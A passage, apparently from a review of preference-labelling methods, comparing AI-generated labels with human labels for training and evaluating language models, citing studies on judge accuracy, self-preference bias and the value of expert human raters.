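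Results from policies trained on AI labels support the same conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' study, human raters judged these policies as good as those trained on human labels for two tasks and better for the third. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training on the human labels as originally collected gave win rates only 1.8 and 0.2 points higher than training on GPT-4o's labels. However, a language model judged the comparisons behind those win rates, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

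The case for human labels is stronger when the task is new or requires expertise. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in AI responses. A majority vote of eight general-purpose judges was less accurate than one small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. The eight judges had no examples of what people thought about such advertising, and pooling their votes couldn't make up for that.

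*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) also cites evidence that LLM judges' agreement with people varies with the task and the raters' expertise. In one study it describes, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of a human panel, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have trusted them.

Judges also tend to favour their own text. This is especially risky when the judge and the policy come from the same model, because training can then reinforce that model's habits whether or not users like them. Tests with similar AI judges would probably not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback can pass on and amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.
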